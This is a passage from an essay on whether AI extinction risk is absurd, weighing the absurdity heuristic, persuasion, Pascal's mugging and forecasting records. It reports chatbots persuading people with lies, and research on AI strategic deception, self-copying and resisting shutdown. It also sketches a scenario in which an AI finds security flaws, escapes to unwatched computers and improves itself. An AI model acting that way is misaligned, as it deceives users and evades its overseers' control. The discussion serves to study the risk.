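His last remedy is to ask why a claim has come to your attention. If you suddenly wonder whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, you can dismiss the idea because nothing singled that number out. Neom deserves more thought because the Saudi government says it will work, and anyone who calls the plan absurd has to explain why a government would waste $500 billion on it. Alexander's explanation was that the king is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to disagree with him. He admitted that this was "pretty much the same thing as Bulverism", which he hates. C. S. Lewis coined that word for explaining how your opponents came to be wrong without first showing that they are wrong.

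The remedy is sound as a matter of probability, because it amounts to asking how likely you would be to hear the claim if it were false. But almost anyone can invent an explanation for why people would make a false claim. A critic who says that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful is treating AI risk the same way Alexander treated Neom. Each explanation needs its own evidence.

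### Persuasive cases for false claims

A sense of absurdity can also protect people from arguments they are not equipped to judge. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019, Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and believed that Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky's book seemed obviously correct to him. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky.

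Alexander changed his mind after reading other cranks. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and others to a lost Ice Age civilization or a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they could not all be true. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what archaeology professors believe. He reasoned that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then sounding convincing is not evidence that an argument is true, and you should keep the probability you started with.

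Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 1,000 of the strange claims you hear is true, and that you can find a persuasive case for 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Out of 100,000 strange claims, 100 are true, and 90 of these have a persuasive case. The other 99,900 are false, and 9,990 of these have one too. A strange claim with a persuasive case therefore has a 90 in 10,080 chance of being true, or about 0.9%. The case makes the claim about nine times more probable, but the claim is still very probably false.

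If you then find independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50, the chance rises to about 31%. A measurement by someone with no part in the dispute might count as independent, but a second essay by the same writer would not, because a person who can write one persuasive essay for a false claim can usually write another.

The starting figure matters just as much. If you had first given the claim a 5% chance, the persuasive case alone would have raised it to 32%. Two people can read the same essay about AI, agree on how persuasive it is, and reasonably disagree widely about whether its conclusion is true, because one of them found it much stranger to begin with. The skilled-arguer problem explains why an essay should not change your mind much, but not how strange the claim should have seemed before you read it.

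You can use Alexander's discovery about the flood to roughly estimate the 10% figure for yourself, by reading the best cases for several theories that cannot all be true and counting how many convince you. If four incompatible theories all do, at least three of them are false, so feeling convinced is not a reliable guide in that subject.

An experiment suggests that for many people the figure is high. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. In the first study, with 1,092 participants, the chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory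 and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracies slightly stronger than those against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5). One participant was 49% sure beforehand that the government controls people's behavior with aircraft trails, and 99% sure after the conversation. After a second conversation, in which the chatbot corrected its false claims, the participant was 10% sure.

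Truth had some advantages. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, so a very large change of mind was a somewhat better sign of a true argument than a small one. When Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to use only accurate information, it raised belief in conspiracies by just 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11. The strength of a persuasive case as evidence therefore depends on whether the person making it feels free to lie. The participants had also picked theories they found half-believable, so we can infer little from the results about how easily a chatbot could persuade people of something they thought ridiculous.

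People who believe in AI risk sometimes point out that most of those who have studied the arguments in depth agree with them, but this can also be true of a false claim. Suppose a case is made in five rounds, and each round persuades a random 60% of its listeners while the rest lose interest and leave. Of 1,000 people who start, about 130 will hear the fifth round and about 78 will be persuaded by it. Most people who hear the whole case therefore accept it, although it persuaded fewer than 8% of those who started. The believers will also find that each skeptic left over an objection that most listeners did not share. A reader discussing this effect under *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* replied that the critics had engaged, but badly, which made their opinions less worth taking seriously. The other side of the exchange agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for the claim, but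 thought the filter very hard to remove. The filter would also help explain why *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical study, found plenty of skepticism in the media but hardly any scholarly work that develops the skeptical position rigorously, since people who think a subject is silly seldom spend years writing about it. Surveys of AI researchers in general are a better guide than the opinions of people who chose to study the risk, although researchers who find the subject silly may not answer those either.

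Rejecting a conclusion can be wise even when you cannot say what is wrong with the argument for it. A law student commenting on Alexander's essay gave the example of *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization. The student had found the legal and scientific arguments for it very convincing, as had nearly everyone involved at the time. The only justice who dissented, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons.

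But people who follow this policy keep whatever beliefs they already have. Alexander noted that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird to people who grew up in certain circles. He also thought that only the few people who still let arguments persuade them can discover that something everybody takes for granted is false. A society probably needs some of these people, as long as everyone else waits for stronger evidence than a persuasive argument.

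### Eight sensible reasons to ignore AI risk

Most people never weigh the arguments, because they first have to decide whether to listen. In 2019 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger listed eight heuristics people use to decide this, all of which lead them to dismiss worries about an AI takeover. He thought many of the resulting reactions rested on misunderstandings, but he described the heuristics as powerful and accurate, and accepted that a person warning about AI can look like a flat-earther at first glance. Hearing an argument out takes time, and the listener may have no good reason to take that one possibility seriously out of thousands.

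Three of the heuristics relied on facts that have since changed. The first was that the only people worried were outsiders such as Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and "the talkative crazy guy next to you on the bus". Krueger knew this was already untrue, and in 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. The second was that researchers' own systems were "dumb as doorknobs", so it was hard to believe they would soon outwit anyone. The chatbots that talked people into conspiracy theories are fair evidence against that. The third was that the danger was too far off to study usefully. People can still argue that it is distant, but they now have to argue with experts such as Christiano, who thinks it may be very near.

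People have predicted disaster from many new technologies and have mostly been wrong, though how much those failures count against the warning about AI depends on which of those technologies resemble it. Extreme predictions in general also tend to fail, because reality is usually more boring. This argument is almost the absurdity heuristic itself, and it is a good reason to start with a low probability, but that probability should still change as evidence arrives. Krueger adds that when extreme changes do happen, they tend to be unpredictable, which should also reduce anyone's confidence that nothing extreme will happen.

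Another heuristic is to distrust a warning when nobody can explain how the harm would come about. Krueger's imaginary skeptic asks whether the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips, is the best that advocates can do. Advocates have since offered better explanations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarizes six accounts of how people might lose control, including one that sets out four premises a critic can attack separately. But if advocates give few details, people call the claim vague, and if they give many, as in *AI 2027*, the story becomes less probable and easier to laugh at.

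The objection that nobody can test the claim combines two objections, as a commenter on Krueger's list pointed out. One is that researchers do better work when they quickly learn whether they are right, which is difficult with a disaster that can happen only once. The commenter had stayed out of the field for years for this reason and still considered the lack of quick feedback a major challenge. The other is that people should trust only what somebody has already verified. That rule fails for some claims about the future. If someone tells you that lamb's blood on the door will save your child tonight, you have to decide whether to use it before you can find out whether it works.

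The last heuristic is that Hollywood came up with the worry before AI researchers did. Even if it did, a film plot is little evidence for or against the worry.

One commenter on Krueger's list, who identified as one of the more senior AI safety researchers, complained that it presented some of the heuristics as straw men and that this put people off the discussion. Others found the heuristics stronger than their wording suggests. One researcher who already knew the arguments for AI risk said that six of the eight still made them distinctly more skeptical, the exceptions being those about outsiders and science fiction.

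How long you should keep using such heuristics depends on how well you can judge the arguments. A publisher's reputation helps you decide whether to open a physics textbook. A physicist who has read the book can then mostly ignore the publisher, but a reader who can't follow the equations should still consider its reputation. Krueger thought that machine-learning researchers, who can follow the technical arguments, should listen when someone they respect makes a good case to them. He was unsure whether they were obliged to consider the subject at all if they had seen only a few headlines about Musk.

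### Turning "it is ridiculous" into an argument

In 2023, someone who took AI risk seriously noticed that the most popular objection was simply that the idea was ridiculous, and tried to work out the reasoning behind that reaction. They arrived at several arguments that people tend to treat as one.

The main trend that extinction would end is the rise in humanity's total consumption, which has lasted about 12,000 years. Plagues and world wars have not ended it, so it seems to be strong evidence that humanity will survive. But in the curve that fits the data, world output is inversely proportional to a power of the number of years left before 2047, so it rises toward infinity as that year approaches and has no meaningful value afterward. Using this curve to rule out disaster requires trusting it, and anyone who trusts it should expect something unprecedented within about twenty years.

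A looser version, that civilization has always recovered and grown, avoids this problem but is subject to survivorship bias. Any civilization that can look back over its history has survived so far, whether the danger was small or it was lucky. The trend is good evidence that ordinary disasters do not stop economic growth, but much weaker evidence about disasters that would leave nobody alive to record them.

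Skeptics also argue that good theories often turn out to be wrong, so a clever theory of AI doom probably will too. The theory's defenders can answer that AI might still do harm in a way they failed to foresee. Whether that answer works depends on what you expect if the theory is wrong, and skeptics expect things to go well because of the 12,000-year trend.

One argument is that learning an idea comes from science fiction should lower your opinion of it. You usually hear about an idea either because it is good or because it makes a good story. Suppose that, of 1,000 ideas about the future, 100 are good and 100 would make a good film, with no connection between the two, so that 10 are both. If you hear about every idea that is either good or filmable, you hear about 190, of which 100, or 53%, are good. Among the filmable ones, only 10% are good.

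But 10% of the original 1,000 ideas were also good. Normally, an idea having reached you is some evidence that it is good, and the film only removes that evidence. It should not make the idea seem worse than one picked at random, and it is irrelevant if the idea would have reached you without the film. AI risk would now reach people without films, because they hear about it from those who build the technology.

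The remaining arguments are that people who warn about AI gain status or donations when others believe them, and that gloomy ideas spread easily online. Both are reasons to discount a warning somewhat, even if it turns out to be true. The person who compiled these arguments still thought the case for AI risk was at least as strong as the case that the risk was ridiculous, and recommended testing gut reactions of absurdity against history.

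### Extraordinary claims

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, made a more demanding version of the objection in 2023. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs it from his interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. In this reconstruction, Andreessen argues that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary and so requires extraordinary proof. He says the arguments for it offer no testable hypothesis, and that a claim nothing could prove false is closer to religion than to science. He also finds the arguments contradictory, because they describe a machine clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to be sent off course by a bug or a blindly followed rule. He concludes that the whole idea is unfounded speculation.

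In terms of probability, the maxim about extraordinary claims is correct. To raise a claim from a 0.1% chance to an even chance, you need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999, whereas a claim that starts at 5% needs only 19. But evidence can be that strong without being remarkable. Suppose a clerk draws a number between one and a million, tells you that it is 282,058, and misreads one number in 1,000. Your confidence in that number should rise from one in a million to 99.9%, because a clerk who misread a different number would hardly ever report that one. People who demand extraordinary proof often picture something spectacular, but an ordinary source is enough if it would very rarely give the same report when the claim is false.

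The maxim also doesn't specify which claims are extraordinary. Andreessen thinks the claim that a machine would turn on people is extraordinary, while Yudkowsky, whom Koçak and colleagues compared with him, thinks this would naturally result from building something smarter than its makers without knowing how to control it. The reconstruction suggests that Andreessen finds the claim extraordinary because he believes the arguments contradict themselves. He would presumably find it less extraordinary if someone convinced him that they didn't.

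The charge of contradiction is the easier one to answer. A system can be very good at achieving a goal that its makers specified badly. A chess program mistakenly set up to lose will lose skillfully. In the scenario that Koçak and colleagues attribute to Yudkowsky, an AI finds security flaws in the computers it runs on, escapes to others where nobody is watching, and improves itself there. A critic can find any of these steps improbable, but they do not contradict one another.

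Andreessen has a better point about testing. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he asked what would falsify the hypothesis and how anyone would know that we were "getting into a danger zone". Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent machine would kill everyone, but researchers can test whether today's systems deceive people or resist shutdown, and advocates should be willing to say which results would make them less worried.

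The same essay shows how dismissing a position as absurd can lead to attacking its supporters. Andreessen wrote that the position was so unscientific and so extreme that he would question its supporters' motives, which he normally would not do. He also wrote that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). This judges AI by its resemblance to a toaster, and it answers a claim that few of his opponents make. A system can pursue a goal without being alive, as a chess program does when it selects moves to win.

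Koçak and colleagues also studied the sources of disagreement across the whole podcast. They used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Two human reviewers checked a sample of the extracted arguments and accepted nearly all of them. Of the underlying disagreements between optimists and pessimists, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts, and 11% about values. The dispute between Andreessen and Yudkowsky was unusual because much of it was about what sort of claim should be considered at all.

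### When a claim is worth checking

It can be sensible to check a claim you don't believe. A check is worthwhile if the probability that the claim is true, times the chance that the check would reveal this, times what you would gain by knowing, is greater than the cost of the check. Suppose a stranger at a party tells you that your house stands over a forgotten mine shaft, and you give this a 0.5% chance. A search of old mining records would cost $40 and would reveal the shaft, if there is one, 80% of the time. If knowing about it in time would save you $200,000, the search is worth 0.005 × 0.8 × $200,000, or $800, so it makes sense to pay $40 for it even though you are almost certain there is no shaft.

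The obvious objection is that anyone can name huge stakes. Suppose the stranger adds that ten billion people will die unless you read his 900-page manuscript. If you simply multiply the stakes by the probability, you should read it even if you think he is almost certainly wrong. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger offers such an enormous reward for your wallet that even a minuscule chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against it, nor met anyone who lives by it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists a 2021 interview with the journalist Tom Chivers, whose title has him calling AI a plausible existential risk but adding that "it feels as if I'm in Pascal's mugging".

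One reply is that a liar can easily add zeros, so without further evidence, the probability you give a threat should fall as its size grows, fast enough that the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. This policy is sensible, though nobody has proved that it always gives the right answer. The rule also depends on how likely you are to find out whether the claim is true, and you would learn almost nothing from reading the manuscript about whether ten billion people were in danger. Your time is limited too, so whether a claim is worth checking depends on what else you could check.

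An argument for taking AI risk seriously is a Pascal's mugging only if it relies on a tiny probability. A warning that a house has a 10% chance of burning down is not a mugging. An advocate who says that even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction should outweigh everything else is making the mugger's argument. If the advocate instead puts the chance at 10%, a skeptic has to dispute that figure rather than call the argument a mugging. Either way, the rule justifies only a check, such as a few evenings of reading. Even a small chance might justify that much effort, but halting the development of a valuable technology would be a major sacrifice and would need a much stronger case.

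### Grading the evidence

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. Uuk and colleagues note that a society that tried to prevent every imaginable risk would exhaust its resources, so it needs some way to choose among them. Their method grades the quality of the evidence for each risk, without considering how strange the risk sounds or estimating its probability.

The researchers began with eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deceiving people strategically, copying itself to other computers and resisting shutdown. They then examined 19 recent studies of these properties. For each study, three of the researchers separately judged whether it measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. A study that failed on any of these criteria counts as speculative.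 A study that passed with reservations on most of them makes the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on what it found. If it did well on most of them, it makes the property highly plausible or highly implausible.

Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, but it remains unclear whether the systems were pursuing a goal or imitating patterns under artificial conditions. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results, so they called it speculative. They rated situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, weakly implausible, though more generous scoring could have reversed that rating. Overall, they judged loss of control weakly plausible.

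Uuk and colleagues stress that this describes the state of the evidence, which can be poor even for a probable event, so it does not mean "unlikely". They covered only systems available up to mid-2025, which newer ones had overtaken by the time the paper appeared in autumn 2026. There is no outside standard for checking their scoring rules, and they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favored striking results.

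The evidence was weakest on realism, with no study doing well on whether its findings would hold in the real world. Perhaps no responsible study of the most dangerous abilities could, since researchers would have to let a dangerous system loose to see what it did. Uuk and colleagues therefore want regulators to expect less evidence for these risks than for simpler ones. A skeptic could fairly object that this sets the lowest standard for the claims that are hardest to test, which is what Andreessen complained about. But Uuk and colleagues do not ask anyone to treat the claims as proven. They recommend funding more realistic tests and independent evaluators, without taking resources away from risks with better evidence.

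## How absurd-sounding forecasts have turned out

Yudkowsky claims that calling ideas about the future "absurd" has predicted it worse than saying "I don't know". This is a claim about history, so one can test it by counting cases. A commenter under *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* doubted that he had counted fairly. The commenter called the things that looked absurd a hundred years ago and have since happened "a highly self-selected sample", because people remember the ridiculed ideas that worked and forget the rest.

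Another commenter quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". Histories of technology may leave out most of the ridiculed forecasts that failed. Suppose that people in 1900 called 1,000 forecasts absurd, and that 20 of them came true. If histories mentioned 15 of the successes and 5 of the 980 failures, their readers would think that three in four ridiculed forecasts had come true, when only one in fifty had.

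The first commenter wanted to look at all the predictions made in 1900 instead, and remembered a list from that year of which maybe half had come true. It may have been the one in the *Ladies' Home Journal*, which included a correct prediction that people would telegraph photographs over any distance and a wrong one that C, X and Q would drop out of the everyday alphabet. *What we got wrong*, by the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), recalls a later forecast that chemical factories would turn rayon underwear into candy by 2000. It also cites *Time* magazine's certainty in 1966 that by 2000 people would travel on ballistic missiles and no viral or bacterial diseases would remain.

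Lists of past predictions are not a fair test of the absurdity heuristic, because people who write down predictions leave out whatever they find ridiculous. Even if half the predictions on a list came true, that would be little evidence about the ideas that were left out. A fair test would collect claims that people called absurd at the time and check how each one turned out. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence is indirect.

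### What it costs to say "absurd"

Another commenter pointed out that calling something absurd is a very strong bet against it. Suppose you call claims absurd when you give them a 1% probability, but one in ten of them comes true. A standard way to score a forecaster is to multiply the probabilities they gave to what happened. Here are the scores of three people who each judge ten such claims, one of which turns out to be true.

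| Probability given to each claim | Score |
|---|---|
| 1% ("absurd") | 0.01 × 0.99⁹ = 0.0091 |
| 10% | 0.10 × 0.90⁹ = 0.0387 |
| 50% ("I don't know") | 0.50¹⁰ = 0.0010 |

The 1% forecaster does about four times worse than the 10% forecaster. Relative to the 10% forecaster, the one miss lowers the 1% forecaster's score by a factor of 10, and the nine correct dismissals together raise it by a factor of only about 2.4. But the 1% forecaster still does about nine times better than the person who says "I don't know", and would do worse than that person only if more than about 15% of the claims came true. That threshold drops to about 10% if "absurd" means one in 1,000, and to about 5% if it means one in a million.

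Yudkowsky's claim is therefore true only if a surprisingly large share of dismissed events happen. That may be the case in politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from experts, and Epstein reports in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) that events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15% of the time. This is almost exactly the break-even rate. But each of Tetlock's questions had three possible outcomes, so someone who knew nothing would give each a probability of one third, and the 1% forecaster does worse than that person once about 10% of the dismissed events occur.

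These were mostly ordinary events, however, such as a government losing power. They show that experts say "impossible" too easily, but they are not evidence about strange-sounding claims in particular. Tetlock's work also partly supports the absurdity heuristic. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of his book about the project, simple rules that predicted the recent past would continue did better than the experts. Expecting what normally happens worked well, though forecasters went wrong when they were nearly certain of it.

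The length of the forecast matters too. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 39% chance of happening at least once in fifty years, if the years are independent. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues note in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that people consistently underestimate how fast such risks add up, and that some simply average the yearly figures and give 1% for the whole period. Over a long period, a person who does this will see many events happen that had seemed absurd, even if each yearly estimate was right.

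### How old technology forecasts scored

The closest thing to a direct test for technology is Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which compared Americans' predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Predictions that things would stay as they were were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change. This gives Yudkowsky some support, because if betting against strange new technology were generally safe, predictions of no change should have been more accurate.

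The most famous list of this kind is from 1967, when the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of them accurate. Kahn and Wiener did well on business computers and satellite broadcasts, and poorly on months-long human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. They had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts, so they were badly overconfident. But a skeptic who dismissed all 100 as absurd and gave each a 1% chance would have scored even worse than someone who gave each a 90% chance, and someone who answered "I don't know" to every forecast would have scored better than both.

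Muehlhauser warns that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we can't tell how surprising the forecasts were at the time. Some of the satellite and computer forecasts may have seemed fairly safe.

Other studies give accuracy figures from 14% to 76%, mostly because they count different things. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, including a war novel. The average score was 76%, with partial credit for partly correct forecasts. The 14% figure, from an earlier study they cite, is for forecasts of eleven years or more, which counted as correct only if they also got the date roughly right. People seem to be much better at predicting what will be invented than when it will be invented.

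Forecasts about information technology were the most accurate. Kott and Perconti found 87% accuracy for sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, against 65% for weapons, armor and vehicles, and the 1967 list shows the same pattern. This is mildly encouraging for people who forecast AI capabilities. But none of these studies counted the technologies that nobody predicted, which probably include most of the ones that would have sounded truly absurd beforehand.

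Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* came closer to measuring how strange forecasts seemed. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and people kept telling him that nobody can predict so far ahead. He hired researchers to score the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. The researchers also rated how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. Of the boldest predictions that the researchers could clearly score, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17.

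The combined figure is 40%, far above the 15% at which calling a prediction absurd starts to do worse than saying "I don't know". Heinlein's own figure is well below 15%, so a reader who had called all of his bold predictions absurd would have done very well. The figures leave out a dozen bold predictions that were too ambiguous to score, and the researchers, who already knew the outcomes, had to guess how bold each prediction had been. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that bold technological forecasts almost never come true.

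### The 2022 tournament

All these studies examined past forecasts that gave no probabilities. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made numerical forecasts about threats to humanity and nearer-term events. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other subjects. They submitted their final forecasts at the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

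By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what then happened in four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
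| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Mathematicians were also surprised when several AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems in July 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians who had dismissed such models as too error-prone began to experiment with them. The superforecasters' 2.3% is close to what people mean by "absurd", but anyone who had said "I don't know" and answered 50% would have given the actual outcome about 22 times as much probability.

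All four tests depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so a forecaster who underestimated that would miss on every one, and the misses shouldn't be counted as four separate failures. But the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the scored questions, a rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster. The institute attributes this partly to its choice of questions, since many were about rare events or things that change slowly.

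Bazir reports that in 2025 the institute's expert panel, LEAP, gave AI a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. By the end of November 2026, AI had solved or substantially helped solve two of them. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recounts how the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, then proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of code that a computer could check.

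Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so a 20% forecast is not a dismissal. Not every bold milestone has arrived on time, either. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether an AI would score above 85% on a set of very hard mathematics problems before 2026, and the answer was no (*Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*).

### From capability to catastrophe

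People who expected rapid progress in AI can fairly say that their critics misjudged it. But the tournament gives little support for concluding that they are therefore probably right about extinction. The institute found no meaningful correlation between how accurate people were on the scored questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were.

How much a surprise about AI's capabilities should change someone's estimate of the danger depends on whether they doubted that AI would become so capable or that such an AI would be dangerous. Suppose one skeptic thought in 2022 that there was a 50% chance of AI surpassing people at most intellectual work this century, and a 1% chance that such an AI would destroy humanity, for a total risk of 0.5%. Becoming certain of the first would only double the total, to 1%. Suppose another skeptic gave the first a 2% chance and the second 50%, for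 a total of 1%. Becoming certain of the first would raise this total to 50%.

Many skeptics are closer to the first type. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. According to its summary, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Different expectations about mathematics tests can't easily explain a gap that large. Wise's study gives another reason for caution, because predictions about the effects of technologies, which would include extinction, were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves.

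### Failed apocalypses

Predictions that the world is about to end have a terrible record. Followers of the preacher William Miller expected the end on October 22, 1844, and the broadcaster Harold Camping announced Judgment Day for May 21, 2011. Critics of AI risk advocacy often compare it with movements like these, but the biologist Paul Ehrlich is a more troubling comparison because he had data. Epstein recounts that Ehrlich insisted in his 1968 best seller *The Population Bomb* that it was too late to prevent hundreds of millions of people from starving within a decade. The population was growing exponentially and the food supply was not. But farmers began planting far more productive crops, and the famine he described never came.

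In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that five metals would get cheaper over the next ten years, and won. Simon was somewhat lucky, since Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most ten-year periods of the twentieth century. Ehrlich's famine forecast failed much more clearly. Other respected experts also made poor forecasts. A Cato Institute writer recalls that experts in *The Book of Predictions*, a collection from around 1980, predicted nuclear war, overpopulation and exotic environmental disasters, but almost nobody predicted the peaceful end of the Soviet empire.

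A defender of AI warnings can say that some predicted disasters do not happen because people listened. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is now slowly recovering. The warning looks like a false alarm to anyone who has forgotten the treaty. This defense does not work for Ehrlich, because he said it was already too late. The list of failed predictions also cannot measure how likely extinction is, because of survivorship bias. It can still show that sincere, confident and sometimes well-qualified people often predict catastrophes that do not happen, so a prediction alone is weak evidence.

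People who believe in powerful AI have also made many wrong forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute, which was then trying to build a superhuman AI, expected to succeed between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Ray Kurzweil, who is known for forecasting accelerating technological progress, made many predictions in 1999 about the year 2019. Karnofsky reports that 52% of them were false, and that false or mostly false predictions outnumbered true or mostly true ones by almost three to one. Some warnings about harm have also not been borne out. OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

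Critics choose these examples selectively, just as admirers choose the Wright brothers, so the examples do not show how often absurd-sounding forecasts fail. Most are mistakes about timing, and by 2026 machines could do much of the intellectual work that Simon had in mind. But a forty-year error matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to halt a technology now, and a forecast is very hard to refute if believers can always move the date.

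### Asteroids

People laughed at the risk of asteroid impact before they accepted it. In 1891 Grove Karl Gilbert, chief geologist of the US Geological Survey, examined a crater in Arizona more than a kilometer wide and concluded that a steam explosion had made it. In 1960 Eugene Shoemaker and two colleagues reported finding coesite there, a form of quartz that forms only at far higher pressure than such an explosion can produce. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two chemists showed that a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out was unusually rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Other researchers identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico in 1991.

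Even then, astronomers who wanted to search for dangerous asteroids complained of a "giggle factor" when they talked to officials. It faded after July 1994, when telescopes watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some of them as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer across, and had done so by about 2011. None of the asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

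People changed their minds after they saw evidence of past impacts and then watched one happen. Theory alone had not persuaded them, although nobody doubted that a large rock moving at 20 kilometers a second would do a lot of damage. Those who laughed at the idea were wrong to think an impact impossible, but an impact in their lifetimes was indeed very unlikely. An asteroid of that size hits the Earth perhaps once in 500,000 years, or about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century, and the search lowered the estimate for this century further.

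An AI takeover would be the first of its kind, so researchers have no past cases to study. They can look for behavior that could contribute to one, such as deception in tests. Evidence can also show that a fear is unfounded. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people went to court to stop it because they thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Nobody has found an equally simple reply to the AI risk claim, or an equally direct proof of it.

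### Which cases are similar?

Finding a base rate for the AI risk claim requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to compare it with. The logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that every event belongs to indefinitely many classes. An insurer might group a man of forty with other men his age, with mountaineers or with diabetics, and would get a different risk of death each time. A narrower class may fit him better, but it contains fewer people.

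The Millennium Prize question shows how much the choice of reference class can matter. An interviewer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* remarked that one solved problem out of seven did not seem like much evidence. One solution in the 25 years since the prizes began suggests a chance of about 4% a year, or 18% over five years, that anyone will solve another, with or without AI. A forecaster who looked instead at mathematics tests that AI had recently passed earlier than expected could have given a much higher figure. The second class turned out to be the better guide, although it would have misled anyone who used it to predict the FrontierMath result.

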